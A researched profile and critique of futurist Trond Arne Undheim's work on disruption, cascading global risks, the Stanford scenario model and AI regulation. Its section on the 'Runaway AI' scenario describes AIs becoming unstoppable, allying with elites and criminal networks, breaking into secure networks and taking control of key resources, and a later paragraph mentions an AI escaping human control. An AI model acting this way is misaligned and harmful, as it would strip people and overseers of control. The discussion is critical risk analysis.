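# Trond Arne Undheim on existential risk, systemic risk and emerging technology

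## Who is Trond Arne Undheim, and what do his books say about technological change?

Trond Arne Undheim is a Norwegian futurist, author and entrepreneur who lives in the United States. He writes about how technology changes society and the large dangers that come with that change. A social scientist by training, he worked for the European Commission, the software company Oracle and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before becoming a research scholar at Stanford University, where he studied global risk.

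Undheim came to the dangers of AI from the study of industries, standards and regulation, while many others who write about them came from computer science or philosophy. He sees AI as one of several risks, along with pandemics, climate change and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms for a purpose), and thinks these risks are worst in combination. That view rests on a general theory of how change happens, which he set out in a series of business books.

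Undheim's work often refers to existential risk and systemic risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A systemic risk arises from the links between parts of a system and can bring down much of the whole. The usual example is the banking crisis of 2008, when losses on American mortgages spread from bank to bank because the banks owed one another money. Many systemic risks, including that one, are not existential, and an asteroid could be existential without being systemic. Undheim studies risks that are both, in which failures spread so far that nobody can repair the damage.

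Undheim's post at Stanford covered both systemic and existential risk. Alibris' *Trond Undheim* gives his title as Research Scholar in Global Systemic Risk, Innovation, and Policy at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), part of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). CISAC's profile, *Trond Arne Undheim*, links to an interview about the 2023 Stanford Existential Risks Conference and to a report on an event where students presented startup ideas for reducing systemic risks. The startup event fits his tendency to see business opportunities in dangers.

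### Career

Undheim took his doctorate at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology on the future of work and artificial intelligence and cognition, according to Atlantic Council's *Trond Undheim*. Later biographies shorten the subject to "the future of work and artificial intelligence". These phrases describe the subject, not the thesis title, and are not evidence of training in building AI. His writing on AI concerns what firms, workers and governments do with it.

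He then did foresight work at the Norwegian Board of Technology and served as National Expert for e-Government at the European Commission, before joining Oracle as Director of Standards Strategy and Policy. These titles come from *Trond Arne Undheim*, the host page of his podcast, Futurized. He spent seven years at MIT, where he taught at the Sloan School of Management and was the first director of MIT Startup Exchange. He co-founded Yegii, which sells insight into technology trends, and became a venture partner at the investment firms Antler and Hitachi Ventures. He was also "ecosystem evangelist" at Tulip, which sells software to factories.

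The author note in IndustryWeek's *3 Core Skills for the AI-Ready Manufacturing Workforce* (2025) gives the dates of Undheim's Stanford post as 2022 to 2024, so the many web pages that still call him a Stanford scholar are out of date. By 2026 he was chief executive of Yegii and an adviser to startups, according to ERE's *Trond Arne Undheim*.

### The four forces

In *Future Tech*, Undheim (2021) argues against technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive and society then adjusts to them. He says people look for a single cause of any change because a simple story helps them cope, and technology is the most convenient one to name. He thinks history does not support that story. In his account, the industrial revolution owed its force to social upheaval in cities, which created both the incentive and the opportunity for machines to spread. He cites Karl Marx, Max Weber and Émile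 Durkheim, who disagreed about much else but all thought that machines alone could not explain the new society.

Undheim defines technology as "knowing how". Knowing how to do something leaves open why anyone would want to do it, what makes it better than what people already have, and what safeguards will prevent its misuse. Social life supplies the motive, business the improvement and regulation the safeguards. He therefore names four forces of disruption, which bring lasting change when they combine: technology, policy, business models and social dynamics, by which he means whether people take something up and pass it on.

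The forces also alter one another. In *Future tech as a disruptive force*, an episode of his podcast about the book, Undheim points out that a new policy can change conditions that scientists had assumed were constant. Consumers are numerous enough to stall all the other forces. Regulation does more than slow change. Clinical trials for new drugs, for example, protect patients and give every company the same rules to compete under.

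Undheim uses the genetic testing company 23andMe as an example of what happens to a firm that attends to only one force. It could read customers' DNA from a saliva sample, but it misjudged what a startup may tell consumers about serious illness. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop selling its health reports, though the agency allowed some of them back from 2015. The company's later history fits Undheim's scheme even better than the part he used. Its science remained sound, but most customers had no reason to buy a second test, and customers lost trust in the company after a data breach in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

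Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of spectacles, is a contrasting case. Kogan Page's summary of *Future Tech* lists it with Amazon's Fire phone among products that show how little a new technology can do alone. The four forces can be applied to its history. The device worked, though imperfectly. It cost 1,500 dollars and had few uses, so it had barely any business model. Bystanders disliked being filmed, some bars and cinemas turned wearers away, and lawmakers asked about privacy. Google withdrew the consumer version in 2015 but kept selling Glass to workplaces until 2023, where employers paid for it and nobody minded the camera. The same technology failed under one set of social and business conditions and survived for some years under another, as one would expect from the theory.

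Both cases are explanations after the event, and with four forces to choose from, one can always find a force that was missing. But in an interview carried in Nasni Consultants' *New book cites 4 forces to create disruption*, Undheim presents understanding the forces as a way to predict the future. To make predictions, he would need a way to tell beforehand which force will fail, or how much of one can make up for the lack of another. Neither his definitions nor his examples provide this.

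His own choice of winners shows the difficulty. Kogan Page names AI, blockchain, robotics, synthetic biology and 3D printing as technologies that last because the forces align. But in the podcast episode, Undheim gives 3D printing as his example of a still unproven technology that nobody can yet produce at scale. AI has plainly moved ahead of the other four. He expected blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, to let ordinary people trade in many fields without a middleman, but it remains mostly a financial instrument.

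The history is also loose in places. Undheim finds few truly novel inventions between 1930 and 1970. His list includes soft-serve ice cream, superglue, the microwave oven and the birth control pill, but omits the transistor, the laser, the nuclear reactor and the communications satellite, which all date from those years. He acknowledges that digital technology was "brewing" in military and industrial laboratories, which largely undercuts his claim. He is also inconsistent about the four forces. On one page of the introduction to *Future Tech*, he lists them as technology, politics, innovation and consumer demand, then a sentence later as skills, technologies, politics and human capital, before settling on the official four.

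None of this refutes the main idea, which most historians of technology would accept in some form. It does suggest that the forces are best used as a checklist, so that one doesn't forget the regulator or the customer. Undheim came close to saying this when he told his interviewer that, without a framework, one ends up mistaking any random signal for a trend. The book's reception gives little further help in judging it. Kogan Page prints an endorsement by Gary Bolles of Singularity University, a Californian training organisation, but this is not an independent review.

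### AI, jobs and the elite of 2030

The book is mostly optimistic about AI. Undheim told the same interviewer that algorithms will eventually help with nearly every human decision, "but perhaps not replace it". He expects the 2020s to be a decade of augmentation, in which machines extend what people can do, and he advises readers to spend time training the most advanced AI they can get, since everyone else who is smart will be doing the same. But he also says that so many new technologies arriving together could have wide-ranging and potentially uncontrollable effects.

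Undheim predicts that by 2030 an elite of knowledge workers "enhanced and enabled by robotic AI" will lead the global labour force. Within a generation, he writes, the roles will probably reverse, leaving an army of AIs and a smaller set of humans who, he hopes, control them. He qualifies this forecast with "unless we take action", which Kogan Page omits from its summary. The condition makes the forecast a warning, and elsewhere in the introduction he says that society must not leave broad expertise to an elite.

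Part of Undheim's prediction was already true when he wrote it, since highly educated people have long run large organisations. The new part is the AI. He was wise to include AI that exists "simply in software", because by the end of 2026 software agents (programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision) had advanced much faster than robots. In December 2025 he told IndustryWeek's readers that factory supervisors must learn to coordinate several such agents at once, though he added that early uses of the skill were still emerging.

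There is less sign of an elite pulling away from everyone else, at least in the factories where Undheim has done most of his work. The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Upskilling the Manufacturing Workforce for AI* describes ordinary employees moving from doing tasks to supervising the machines and AI that do them. Machines have not emptied the factories either, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put manufacturing employment at 12.6 million in August 2026, slightly up on May. These figures cover one sector of one country, so they cannot settle a claim about the world's labour force. The claim would be hard to settle with any figures, because Undheim never specifies what it would mean for an elite to "lead" the labour force, or how one could tell if it did not.

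The longer-term forecast, that a small number of humans will oversee an army of AIs, is the more serious one, and Undheim plays it down too quickly. He recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that a richer society would hardly need to work, and that people kept working long hours anyway because "that is who we are". He expects them to find other work again. But Keynes was wrong about how much leisure people would choose while employers still needed them. His example doesn't show whether employers will still need people once AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

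Undheim advises individuals to become polymaths. He distinguishes the T-shaped expert, who has one deep specialty and broad general knowledge, from the Pi-shaped expert, who has two specialties, like the two legs of the Greek letter π. Kogan Page describes the goal as deep expertise in one domain and a good acquaintance with dozens. In the introduction, Undheim sets a more demanding ideal of expertise in two or more domains, deep immersion in a dozen others, and results that benefit humanity. Because few people can follow more than a handful of topics in depth, he recommends letting machines do the first sifting. On the podcast, he said that he has software select material from a short list of publishers he trusts, and then he sorts the results under the forces of disruption.

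### The factory floor

*Augmented Lean* (2022), which Undheim wrote with Natan Linder, extends the case for augmentation to manufacturing. "Lean" is the method, developed at Toyota, of cutting every step that adds no value. Undheim and Linder want technology to extend factory workers' abilities, and they reject the ideal of a factory that runs day and night without people. They recommend simple no-code tools, software that workers assemble from ready-made blocks without programming, so that the people who know the process can change it without waiting for the IT department.

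Tulip sells such tools. Linder is its co-founder and chief executive, and IndustryWeek's 2026 biography, *Trond Undheim*, still lists Undheim as Tulip's ecosystem evangelist, although Alibris describes him as formerly with the company. The connection doesn't make the argument wrong, since someone who has watched hundreds of operators use a system knows things that an outsider doesn't. But the claim that the approach is worthwhile needs more support than Linder and Undheim's word.

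The evidence is thin. In *Building the Augmented Manufacturing Workforce*, Undheim (2025) describes a biopharmaceutical company that replaced an 80-page paper procedure with digital instructions and cut the time to change over a production line from 14 days to 3. The reduction is striking, but much of it may come from no longer passing paper round for signatures. He also reports that unplanned stoppages fell by 30 per cent at a Midwestern manufacturer after it retrained its technicians in when to trust the software that predicts breakdowns. He names neither company and compares neither with a plant that did not make the same change. The gains of 30 to 40 per cent that he cites in IndustryWeek were self-reported by early adopters. The one piece of outside research he mentions found that augmented-reality instructions generally reduce assembly errors but often slow the work.

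*The Platinum Workforce* (2025) extends the argument to AI and training. Undheim complains that employers spend heavily on courses but rarely find out whether workers gained any skills. One chief executive had spent $2.3 million preparing a production team for AI. When Undheim asked how many of the workers could now run the new lines unsupervised, the executive admitted that the company did not measure it. Undheim recommends testing what workers can do, training them for the particular gap, testing them again, and expanding only the training that worked. This advice is good and hardly depends on the rest of his theory.

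The publisher's summary of *The Platinum Workforce* (NewSouth Books) lists collaboration with AI and an "interoperability mindset" (the ability to make different systems, departments and companies work together) as the two core skills that the training should teach. It also lists ten complementary skills, ranging from mediation to "psycho-resilience". In two articles published a day apart in December 2025, Undheim gave two different lists of three skills. Both include the core pair, but one adds the coordination of AI agents and the other adds "systems intuition", a feel for how a change in one part of a plant affects all the others.

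Judgement about when to overrule the machine is central to all of them. A machinist with twenty years' experience should recognise when the AI's tool path is better than habit, and also when the state of the metal or the temperature of the shop makes it worse. This assumes that such cases exist and that the worker can identify them. They surely exist today, but they will become rarer as the systems improve, and a person who is right to intervene once in a thousand times gets little practice at it. Undheim's 2021 forecast, which includes an army of AIs, points towards that world. In 2022 he and Linder thought that humans and machines would need 20 to 50 years of honing each other's skills, perhaps more. Three years later he reported that the vision was arriving faster than they had anticipated. This is good news for augmentation only if augmentation does not turn out to be a short stage on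 the way to replacement.

He also relies on a dated prediction of a labour shortage. In *Future Tech* he cites a 2018 study by the Manufacturing Institute, an American industry body, which projected that 2.4 million manufacturing jobs would be waiting for skilled workers by 2028. In December 2025 he writes that Deloitte, the consultancy that worked on that study, projects 2.4 million unfilled jobs "over the next decade". This appears to be the 2018 figure with a later end date. The Manufacturing Leadership Council reports 481,000 vacancies in June 2026, less than 4% of posts. A count of vacancies on one date cannot refute a ten-year total, but this one fits a tight labour market better than a collapse.

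### From failure to catastrophe

Undheim's two books from 2020 move towards the subject of risk. *Disruption Games* argues that only repeated failure, not success, breeds success, according to the description on Reedsy's *Trond Undheim*. Undheim thinks people learn more by failing slowly and painfully than by failing fast, as Silicon Valley prefers, because slow failure leaves time to understand what went wrong. There is clearly some truth in this, but the evidence we hear is skewed because people who keep failing without ever succeeding don't write business books.

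The doctrine is harder to apply to existential risk, his later subject, because people have to survive a failure to learn from it. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so researchers can study only smaller failures that resemble it.

The coronavirus pandemic was such a failure, and in *Future Tech* Undheim hopes it will serve as a dress rehearsal for worse pandemics and for extreme climate change. *Pandemic Aftermath*, written while the virus was still spreading, is his first extended study of a shock passing through a whole society. It offers five scenarios built on the forces of disruption. Each is a plausible account of how the future might unfold, meant to help planners prepare rather than to be judged as a prediction.

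The predictions he did make at the time have a mixed record. He thought the pandemic might set off a fourth industrial revolution that would not otherwise have happened. The biggest technological development of the following years was the rise of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which grew out of research that was well under way before the pandemic. He also thought people would need to spread out to avoid contagion. Much office work did move home, but the big cities did not empty. In early 2021 he suggested that creating suddenly needed vaccines might take far longer than people wished, although the first Covid-19 vaccines had been in use since December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. He was right to expect that biotechnology would make vaccines much quicker to produce.

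A change in the theory lasted longer than any of these forecasts. The virus did not fit the four forces. It came from an animal, spread into society, and only then reached science, where it set off the race for a vaccine. Undheim therefore added a fifth element surrounding the other four, the physical environment, which he calls a "contextual force". Kogan Page still sold the book as being about four forces, but the title of its first chapter and the standing description of his podcast include all five.

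With the fifth force added, the scheme could describe disasters as well as products. It had been used to identify which force was missing in the case of Google Glass, and it could now be used to trace where a shock such as a pandemic enters and which force it reaches next. Undheim took this version to Stanford and made it the framework for his study of cascading risks, his term for connected risks that amplify each other in chains of events. He had already begun to look further ahead than the three to five years over which *Future Tech* was meant to help executives profit from change. In the interview about the book, he reckoned that humanity has about 500 years left on the planet, "if we are lucky". He gave no calculation, and the five forces could not have supplied one, because they identify where a shock may spread but not how likely it is to spread from one force to the next.

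## How does he think global risks combine, and what did his scenario study find?

Undheim uses the term "cascading risks" for connected risks that amplify one another. They are the subject of Undheim and Ahmad's *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* (2024), which defines them as chains of events that have several causes and cause damage that spreads into related systems.

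The idea comes from disaster research. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, its ash grounded aircraft across Europe, and factories on other continents ran short of parts. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Texas in 2017, a chemical plant near Houston lost the power that kept its chemicals cold, and they caught fire. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued decades earlier that accidents are inevitable in tightly coupled systems such as nuclear power stations, where one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

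Researchers can trace the links in such cases. Undheim and Ahmad apply the idea to humanity as a whole, where there are no past cases to trace, and they admit that their catastrophes go far beyond the scale disaster researchers use to grade cascades. As historical parallels, they cite the falls of the Maya, Rome, the British Empire and the Third Reich. They rightly say that each had many causes, but people survived all four, and the fall of the Third Reich hardly harmed humanity's prospects.

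The most original part of Undheim's theory is his claim that even mid-range risks may become systemic and contribute to an existential outcome, depending on the order in which they occur and how strongly they interact. He argued this in an April 2023 talk, according to CISAC's *How Cascading Risks from Technology, Geopolitics, and Ecology Accumulate* (2023). If he is right, anyone who studies only the biggest risks, one at a time, will miss part of the threat.

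He concludes that preparing heavily for one large risk can be dangerous if one has misjudged how the risks combine. Nobody knows beforehand which of several severe risks most needs containing, and a government that has put its money and attention into one may miss the others. Undheim and Ahmad imagine a world where people are so busy repairing the damage from climate disasters that nobody watches for the next industrial accident. They object to the words "trigger", "domino" and "tipping point", which they find too mechanical for causes this entangled. They recommend a portfolio of measures, preferably ones that work against several risks at once.

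A better example of how a sensible measure against one risk can worsen another came from a 2023 conference that Undheim helped to run. Florian Jehn of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, looked at how today's environmental policies would affect the survivors of a nuclear war. As the historian Paul Edwards recounts in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, nitrogen that now pollutes the soil could feed crops if factories stopped making fertiliser, and limiting global warming could make a nuclear winter colder. Neither effect is a reason to keep polluting.

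The argument is weaker as a guide to spending. If one risk is much more likely than the rest, or much cheaper to reduce, it should get most of the money even if all the risks interact. Undheim and Ahmad concede that their study gives no reason to stop worrying about any single risk.

### The Cascading Risks Study

Undheim examined such combinations mainly through the Cascading Risks Study, which he ran day to day at SERI under Stephen Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine. The study included five scenarios for 2075, a survey, a board game and an economic model.

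In Growth and Collapse, decades of boom end when a new energy technology fails disastrously. By then, nations have depleted the resources they are fighting over. In Climate Cataclysm, famine, extreme weather, war and disease cut the world's population to a fifth of its 2025 level. In World War III, a regional war that begins in 2055 turns nuclear and brings down global trade and finance. In Runaway AI, AI systems become unstoppable with the help of the social groups that funded them. In Synthetic Biology Unleashed in the Wild, engineered compounds leak from two laboratories, disrupt photosynthesis and contaminate drinking water.

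The board game was meant for three-hour focus groups of discussion and play. Undheim also planned a seven-hour role-play at Stanford's emergency operations centre. In its call for participants, *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative asks for 25 people willing to give up their phones and face runaway AI, a pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash, all within days of one another. Such games can alert players to links they had not thought of, but can't establish that the links are real, because the designer put them there.

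The survey had 145 respondents, whom Undheim (2023) describes in *Scenarios 2075* as an expert sample. They did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Technology worried them most, particularly biotechnology and AI, and above all the two combined.

The term "expert" fits this sample only loosely. SERI recruited through an open online call, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, which invited scientists, economists and futurists, but also activists, students and anyone likely to be affected by future risks, from the age of 20. Those who left an email address would get early access to the scenarios, an invitation to SERI's annual event and consideration as a guest on Undheim's podcast. People who answer a call like this are probably more worried about extinction than most, and the sample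 cannot represent experts who never saw the call or chose not to take part.

This bias makes the answer about 2075 more interesting. The survey included summaries of all five scenarios, in which humanity is dying out or civilisation is collapsing by that date, yet a worried group of respondents still thought 2075 was too early for extinction. The other findings are less impressive. Undheim takes the survey to confirm that his five forces of disruption are relevant, but he had built the scenarios from those forces, and two of the five scenarios concern the same technologies that the respondents then picked out.

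### How the model works

Undheim and Ahmad then tried to quantify the scenarios. They wanted 64 indicators but settled for 19, because data were scarce and many of the measures overlapped. The 19 include the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of sequencing a genome, trade, patents, military spending, population growth and carbon dioxide in the air. Some are odd choices, such as using adult obesity to measure health security when the scenarios include a drought that destroys half the world's food production.

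Undheim and Ahmad project each indicator to 2075 using its compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would produce its total growth over a period. Each catastrophe changes these rates, by 50 per cent for a high shock, 30 per cent for a medium shock and up to 10 per cent for a low shock. A high negative shock therefore cuts growth of 3 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. They model the length of the damage on the Great Depression of the 1930s, so it lasts about a decade and is worst in the first five to seven years.

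| Scenario | Main changes to growth rates | GDP in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Collapse | Up by half in 2030–50, then down by half | Falls in 2050, probably recovers by 2075 |
| Climate Cataclysm | Down 30 per cent in 2040–75, with a high shock in 2055 | Drops sharply, recovers by 2075 |
| Runaway AI | Up by half from 2050, but down by half for social indicators | Rises steeply |
| Synthetic Biology | Down by half from 2040, except for technology and the economy | Rises at the baseline rate or faster |
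| World War III | Down by half from 2055, with GDP 80 per cent below its 2025 level by 2070 | Barely regains its 2025 level by 2075 |

To combine the scenarios, Undheim and Ahmad merge the indicators into indices for six areas: technology, the economy, governance, social dynamics, ecology and health. They then model three combinations: Runaway AI with Synthetic Biology, Climate Cataclysm with Runaway AI, and Growth and Collapse with Climate Cataclysm and a crisis of governance. The indices shrink in these combinations and hardly rebound before 2075, whereas most of them only grew more slowly in the single scenarios. In a fourth combination, the "monster scenario", every catastrophe happens, and Undheim and Ahmad multiply the downward effect by a further 1.1 to 1.3 as the model's interaction term.

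Undheim and Ahmad conclude that the world would recover within 25 years from any one catastrophe, but perhaps not from several close together around 2050. According to their abstract, three to five catastrophes with a modest interaction effect would put humanity on a path towards extinction through economic decline alone. The number varies within the article. If two catastrophes together do double the damage of one, the severe effects begin only with five to seven, but in the conclusion they put the threshold at two or more. They also find that once enough large catastrophes fall close together, their order makes no difference, which is awkward for a theory that emphasizes how risks are arranged.

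### What produces the collapse

A slowdown alone cannot produce these results. Suppose the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year, a little below the 3.5 per cent average that Undheim and Ahmad use. It slightly more than doubles in 25 years. If a high shock halves the growth rate for the whole period, output ends about 31 per cent below trend but still 45 per cent above where it started.

A collapse requires growth to turn negative and stay negative. The article gives no rates for this decline, but at an illustrative 1.5 per cent a year, output would be 31 per cent below its starting point after 25 years. Multiplying the annual decline by 1.3, the top of the range for the monster scenario, would raise the loss to 39 per cent. The interaction term adds relatively little, and most of the loss comes from the assumption that the economy shrinks and barely recovers.

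Even the larger decline would be far from extinction. If the economy had grown by 3 per cent a year from 2025 until the disasters of 2050, it would still be 28 per cent bigger in 2075 than in 2025. Output would have to shrink by nearly 3 per cent a year for 25 years to return to the 2025 level, which supported more than eight billion people.

The contrast between one catastrophe and several is therefore mostly an assumption. Undheim and Ahmad assume that the world can recover from a single catastrophe, as it did from the Great Depression, but largely not from a combination. They may be right, since a country whose neighbours are all in ruins has nobody to borrow from or trade with. But showing this would take evidence about how recoveries fail, which the model doesn't provide. The single catastrophes also involve more than one risk. Climate Cataclysm includes war and disease, and Undheim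 and Ahmad themselves say that Growth and Collapse is in effect a cascade.

A more basic problem is that the model contains no cascades. Undheim and Ahmad chose to place the catastrophes close together, and none of them makes another more likely. If five independent catastrophes each had a one in ten chance of happening by 2075, the chance of three or more would be below 1 per cent, and the chance of three within a few years would be smaller still. If a world war made a laboratory leak or a loss of control over AI much more likely, these chances could be many times higher. The case for worrying about cascades depends on how strong such links are. Undheim and Ahmad claim support for their hypothesis that two or more hazards would drastically increase the odds of an existential catastrophe, but their model cannot support this because it contains no probabilities.

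Economic decline is also a poor proxy for deaths. In the Climate Cataclysm story, four-fifths of the population is gone and the rest lack food and clean water, yet in the model GDP recovers by 2075. To match the output of 2025, each survivor would have to produce five times as much as a person did then. GDP keeps rising in the synthetic biology scenario because Undheim and Ahmad expect the new industry to make up for the losses, and because they leave out the long-term ecological damage. In the World War III scenario, GDP falls to a fifth of its 2025 level by 2070 and returns to its 2025 level by 2075. While governments were collapsing, the economy would have to grow by about 38 per cent a year, more than twice China's growth in the best year of its boom after 1978.

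Conversely, a depression need not kill many people. In one of the studies that Undheim and Ahmad cite on the Great Depression, José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found that American life expectancy rose during its worst years. The greater danger is that people can no longer get essential goods. In CISAC's published discussion of the 2023 conference, Luby said that trade in these goods depends on trust, and that if several risks undermine that trust, communities run short of energy, water and food. GDP could fall by the same amount whether the world lost a third of its luxuries or a third of its food, but losing the food would cause starvation.

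Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these limits. They present the model as a set of if-then conditions and say that even the monster scenario did not reach human extinction. They measured effects only through economic growth, did not trace how one event leads to the next, and want later studies to include mortality. They argue that these simplifications make the model conservative, since real catastrophes would do harm that growth rates leave out. That is a fair answer about deaths, but it does not address the pessimistic assumption that the world hardly recovers for 25 years, which accounts for most of the result.

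### From a study to a field

*In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024) compares the long-running scenario programmes of the oil company Shell, the UN's climate panel (IPCC), the Washington think tank CSIS, the Millennium Project and the US National Intelligence Council. Undheim interviewed people who worked on the programmes and read their publications. He found three practices worth copying: basing narratives on strong data, keeping to plausible stories and avoiding wild cards, and planning how to engage an audience with the results. He also thought that such efforts needed a shared vocabulary, more open methods and a theory of how change cascades.

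The Cascading Risks Study does well on engagement, with its videos and games, but less well on the other criteria. Growth and Collapse assumes a thousandfold rise in energy output by 2050, which is a wild card. For the single scenarios, the model article shows the curves for GDP and trade and refers readers to a "data room" for the other 17 curves. In place of the link, the published version still has a note that it was removed to preserve the authors' anonymity, but Undheim and Ahmad offer the raw data on request.

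He also wanted a field of research on these questions. The Stanford conference of April 2023 was a first step and focused on how one risk may amplify or diminish another (Freeman Spogli Institute, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, 2023). *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards, 2023) collects the papers, which came from disciplines including history, ethics, psychology and political science. In the closing paper, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity* (2023), Undheim argues that cascades of "merely" catastrophic risks could together endanger the foundations of society, and that studying them requires methods from many disciplines at once. He suspects that governing such cascades may be harder than understanding the technologies behind them, and he doubts that ordinary politics has the tools to do it.

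The case for breadth is sound, since an epidemiologist is unlikely to notice a weakness in the banking system. But the model does not test the claim about risks that are catastrophic but not existential. Most of its starting scenarios end in extinction or something close to it, so combining them is weak evidence of what several smaller disasters could do together.

SERI kept working on combined risks after Undheim's post ended in 2024. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2025) announced a symposium on the risks that emerge where global challenges meet the policies meant to reduce them. The 2026 meeting was about emerging technologies, and the agenda in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) does not list Undheim as a speaker.

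Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, a group based mainly at Cambridge, have since given a clearer account of how risks combine. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025) defines a global catastrophe by the loss of life and well-being, with the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide to its size. This definition avoids the problem with GDP. The paper uses "compound risk" for disasters in which several hazards occur at once, a term that fits the Stanford model better than "cascading risk".

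They also allow for feedbacks that stabilize a system, as well as those that drive it out of control. Undheim's definition leaves out the stabilizing kind, and his multiplier can only make matters worse, but some disasters would limit others. In his own climate and AI scenario, for example, the world runs short of clean power and AI progress stalls for a time. A model with both kinds of link might give a more or less hopeful outlook than his, depending on which kind was stronger.

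Arnscheidt and colleagues offer concepts but no forecast, so they cannot say how great the danger is. Their most useful distinction is between a hazard, such as an asteroid or a drought, and the vulnerability of the world it strikes. They argue that earlier research paid too much attention to hazards. This supports Undheim's preference for measures that work against several risks, because a government can reduce a vulnerability without knowing which hazard will come first. A food reserve, for example, would help after a war, a volcanic winter or a failed harvest.

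## Does he think AI threatens humanity, and how would he regulate it?

In October 2023 Undheim went on DataFramed, a podcast from the online training company DataCamp, to discuss whether AI is an existential risk. His answer was "Yes and no". He thought AI could become a very serious risk, but that year's alarm was overblown.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted that sentence to the European Parliament.

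It is hard to say whether this was too much alarm or too little. People in the industry share their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Much depends on how one expects the catastrophe to happen.

Undheim doubts that an AI would decide by itself to take over. He expects harm from people who collude and use AI, and from dependence on embedded systems that become too costly to remove. These dangers can reinforce each other, since a group that controls such a system has great power even if the system has no aims of its own.

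The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system illustrates such dependence, though it is ordinary software. From 1999 Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in the system could have caused the shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025, because thousands of branches relied on it and the replacement was late. An AI system that ran a power grid could be even harder to remove, especially if the people who used to do the work had left.

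### The runaway AI scenario

Undheim illustrates the danger most fully in the runaway AI scenario from his study of the world in 2075, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* summarizes. In this scenario, AIs lack general intelligence for the first few decades after 2025. By 2045 the world's top 100 supercomputers all have quantum processors, and around 2050 they begin to change in unforeseen ways. The AIs become unstoppable because certain social groups fund them and agree with what people later understand to be "the AI's intentions and agenda". The result is a "hybrid collaboration" between people and machines.

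In Undheim and Ahmad's attempt to model the scenario, society fully accepts AI by 2050. Alliances of AIs and elites then defeat every attempt to keep AI out of key institutions, and by 2070 the governing class consists of cyborgs with IQs above 250. The economy booms, but particular elites gain the most, and conflicts between states multiply.

In the version of this scenario that adds climate collapse, the elites include criminal networks and rogue states, which help AI get into secure networks worldwide. Most major economies lose their governments, and only the few places that still run mostly without digital systems escape chaos. In the "monster scenario", where every catastrophe happens, humanity loses control of its key resources mostly because AIs know more about the weaknesses of those systems than any team of human experts.

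The story fits poorly with Undheim's doubt that an AI would take over of its own accord. If people come to agree with the AIs' agenda, the AIs must already have one. Human help explains how the AIs get money and access, but not where their agenda comes from. That is the central question for alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

But the scenario does illustrate a point that people can miss when they discuss alignment, which is that an obedient AI's safety depends on whom it obeys. The disaster is possible because Undheim's AIs are aligned with the groups that financed them.

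The quantum processors add little to the scenario. Quantum computers can solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules, much faster than ordinary computers, but the scenario doesn't explain why they would transform AI, which has progressed since 2023 on conventional chips. Undheim's dates also look too late. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios in September 2026 that the company's models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman has a commercial interest in saying so, but a government that planned around Undheim's dates would expect to have until about 2050 to prepare, and it almost certainly has much less time.

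### How he would regulate AI

Undheim favours regional regimes in the European Union, the United States and China that share some principles. A month after his interview, all three signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They have found it harder to agree on how to respond. The EU passed a binding AI Act in 2024. In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

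He wants AI systems to be explainable, transparent and verifiable. A bank with an explainable system can tell a customer why it refused a loan. A system is transparent if outsiders can see how the developer built it and what data went into it, and verifiable if somebody other than the developer can check that it works as described. A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, anyone can download the billions of numbers that make up an open model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Verification is probably the hardest demand to meet, because testers can find dangerous behaviour but can't prove that none remains.

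He also wants infrastructure that can fail in one region without failing everywhere. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers all over the world at once. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals on several continents. If CrowdStrike had released the update in stages, most customers would have avoided the crash.

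This fear of a single point of failure conflicts with Undheim's hope for a global framework. If every country has the same rules, a mistake in them affects every country. Separate regimes limit the damage and let governments learn from one another. But they offer little protection against an AI that escapes human control, because it could spread from whichever country had the weakest rules. A sensible compromise would be to agree worldwide on a few limits for the most dangerous systems and leave other rules to the regions. Undheim's shared principles could serve as those limits if they were specific enough to enforce.

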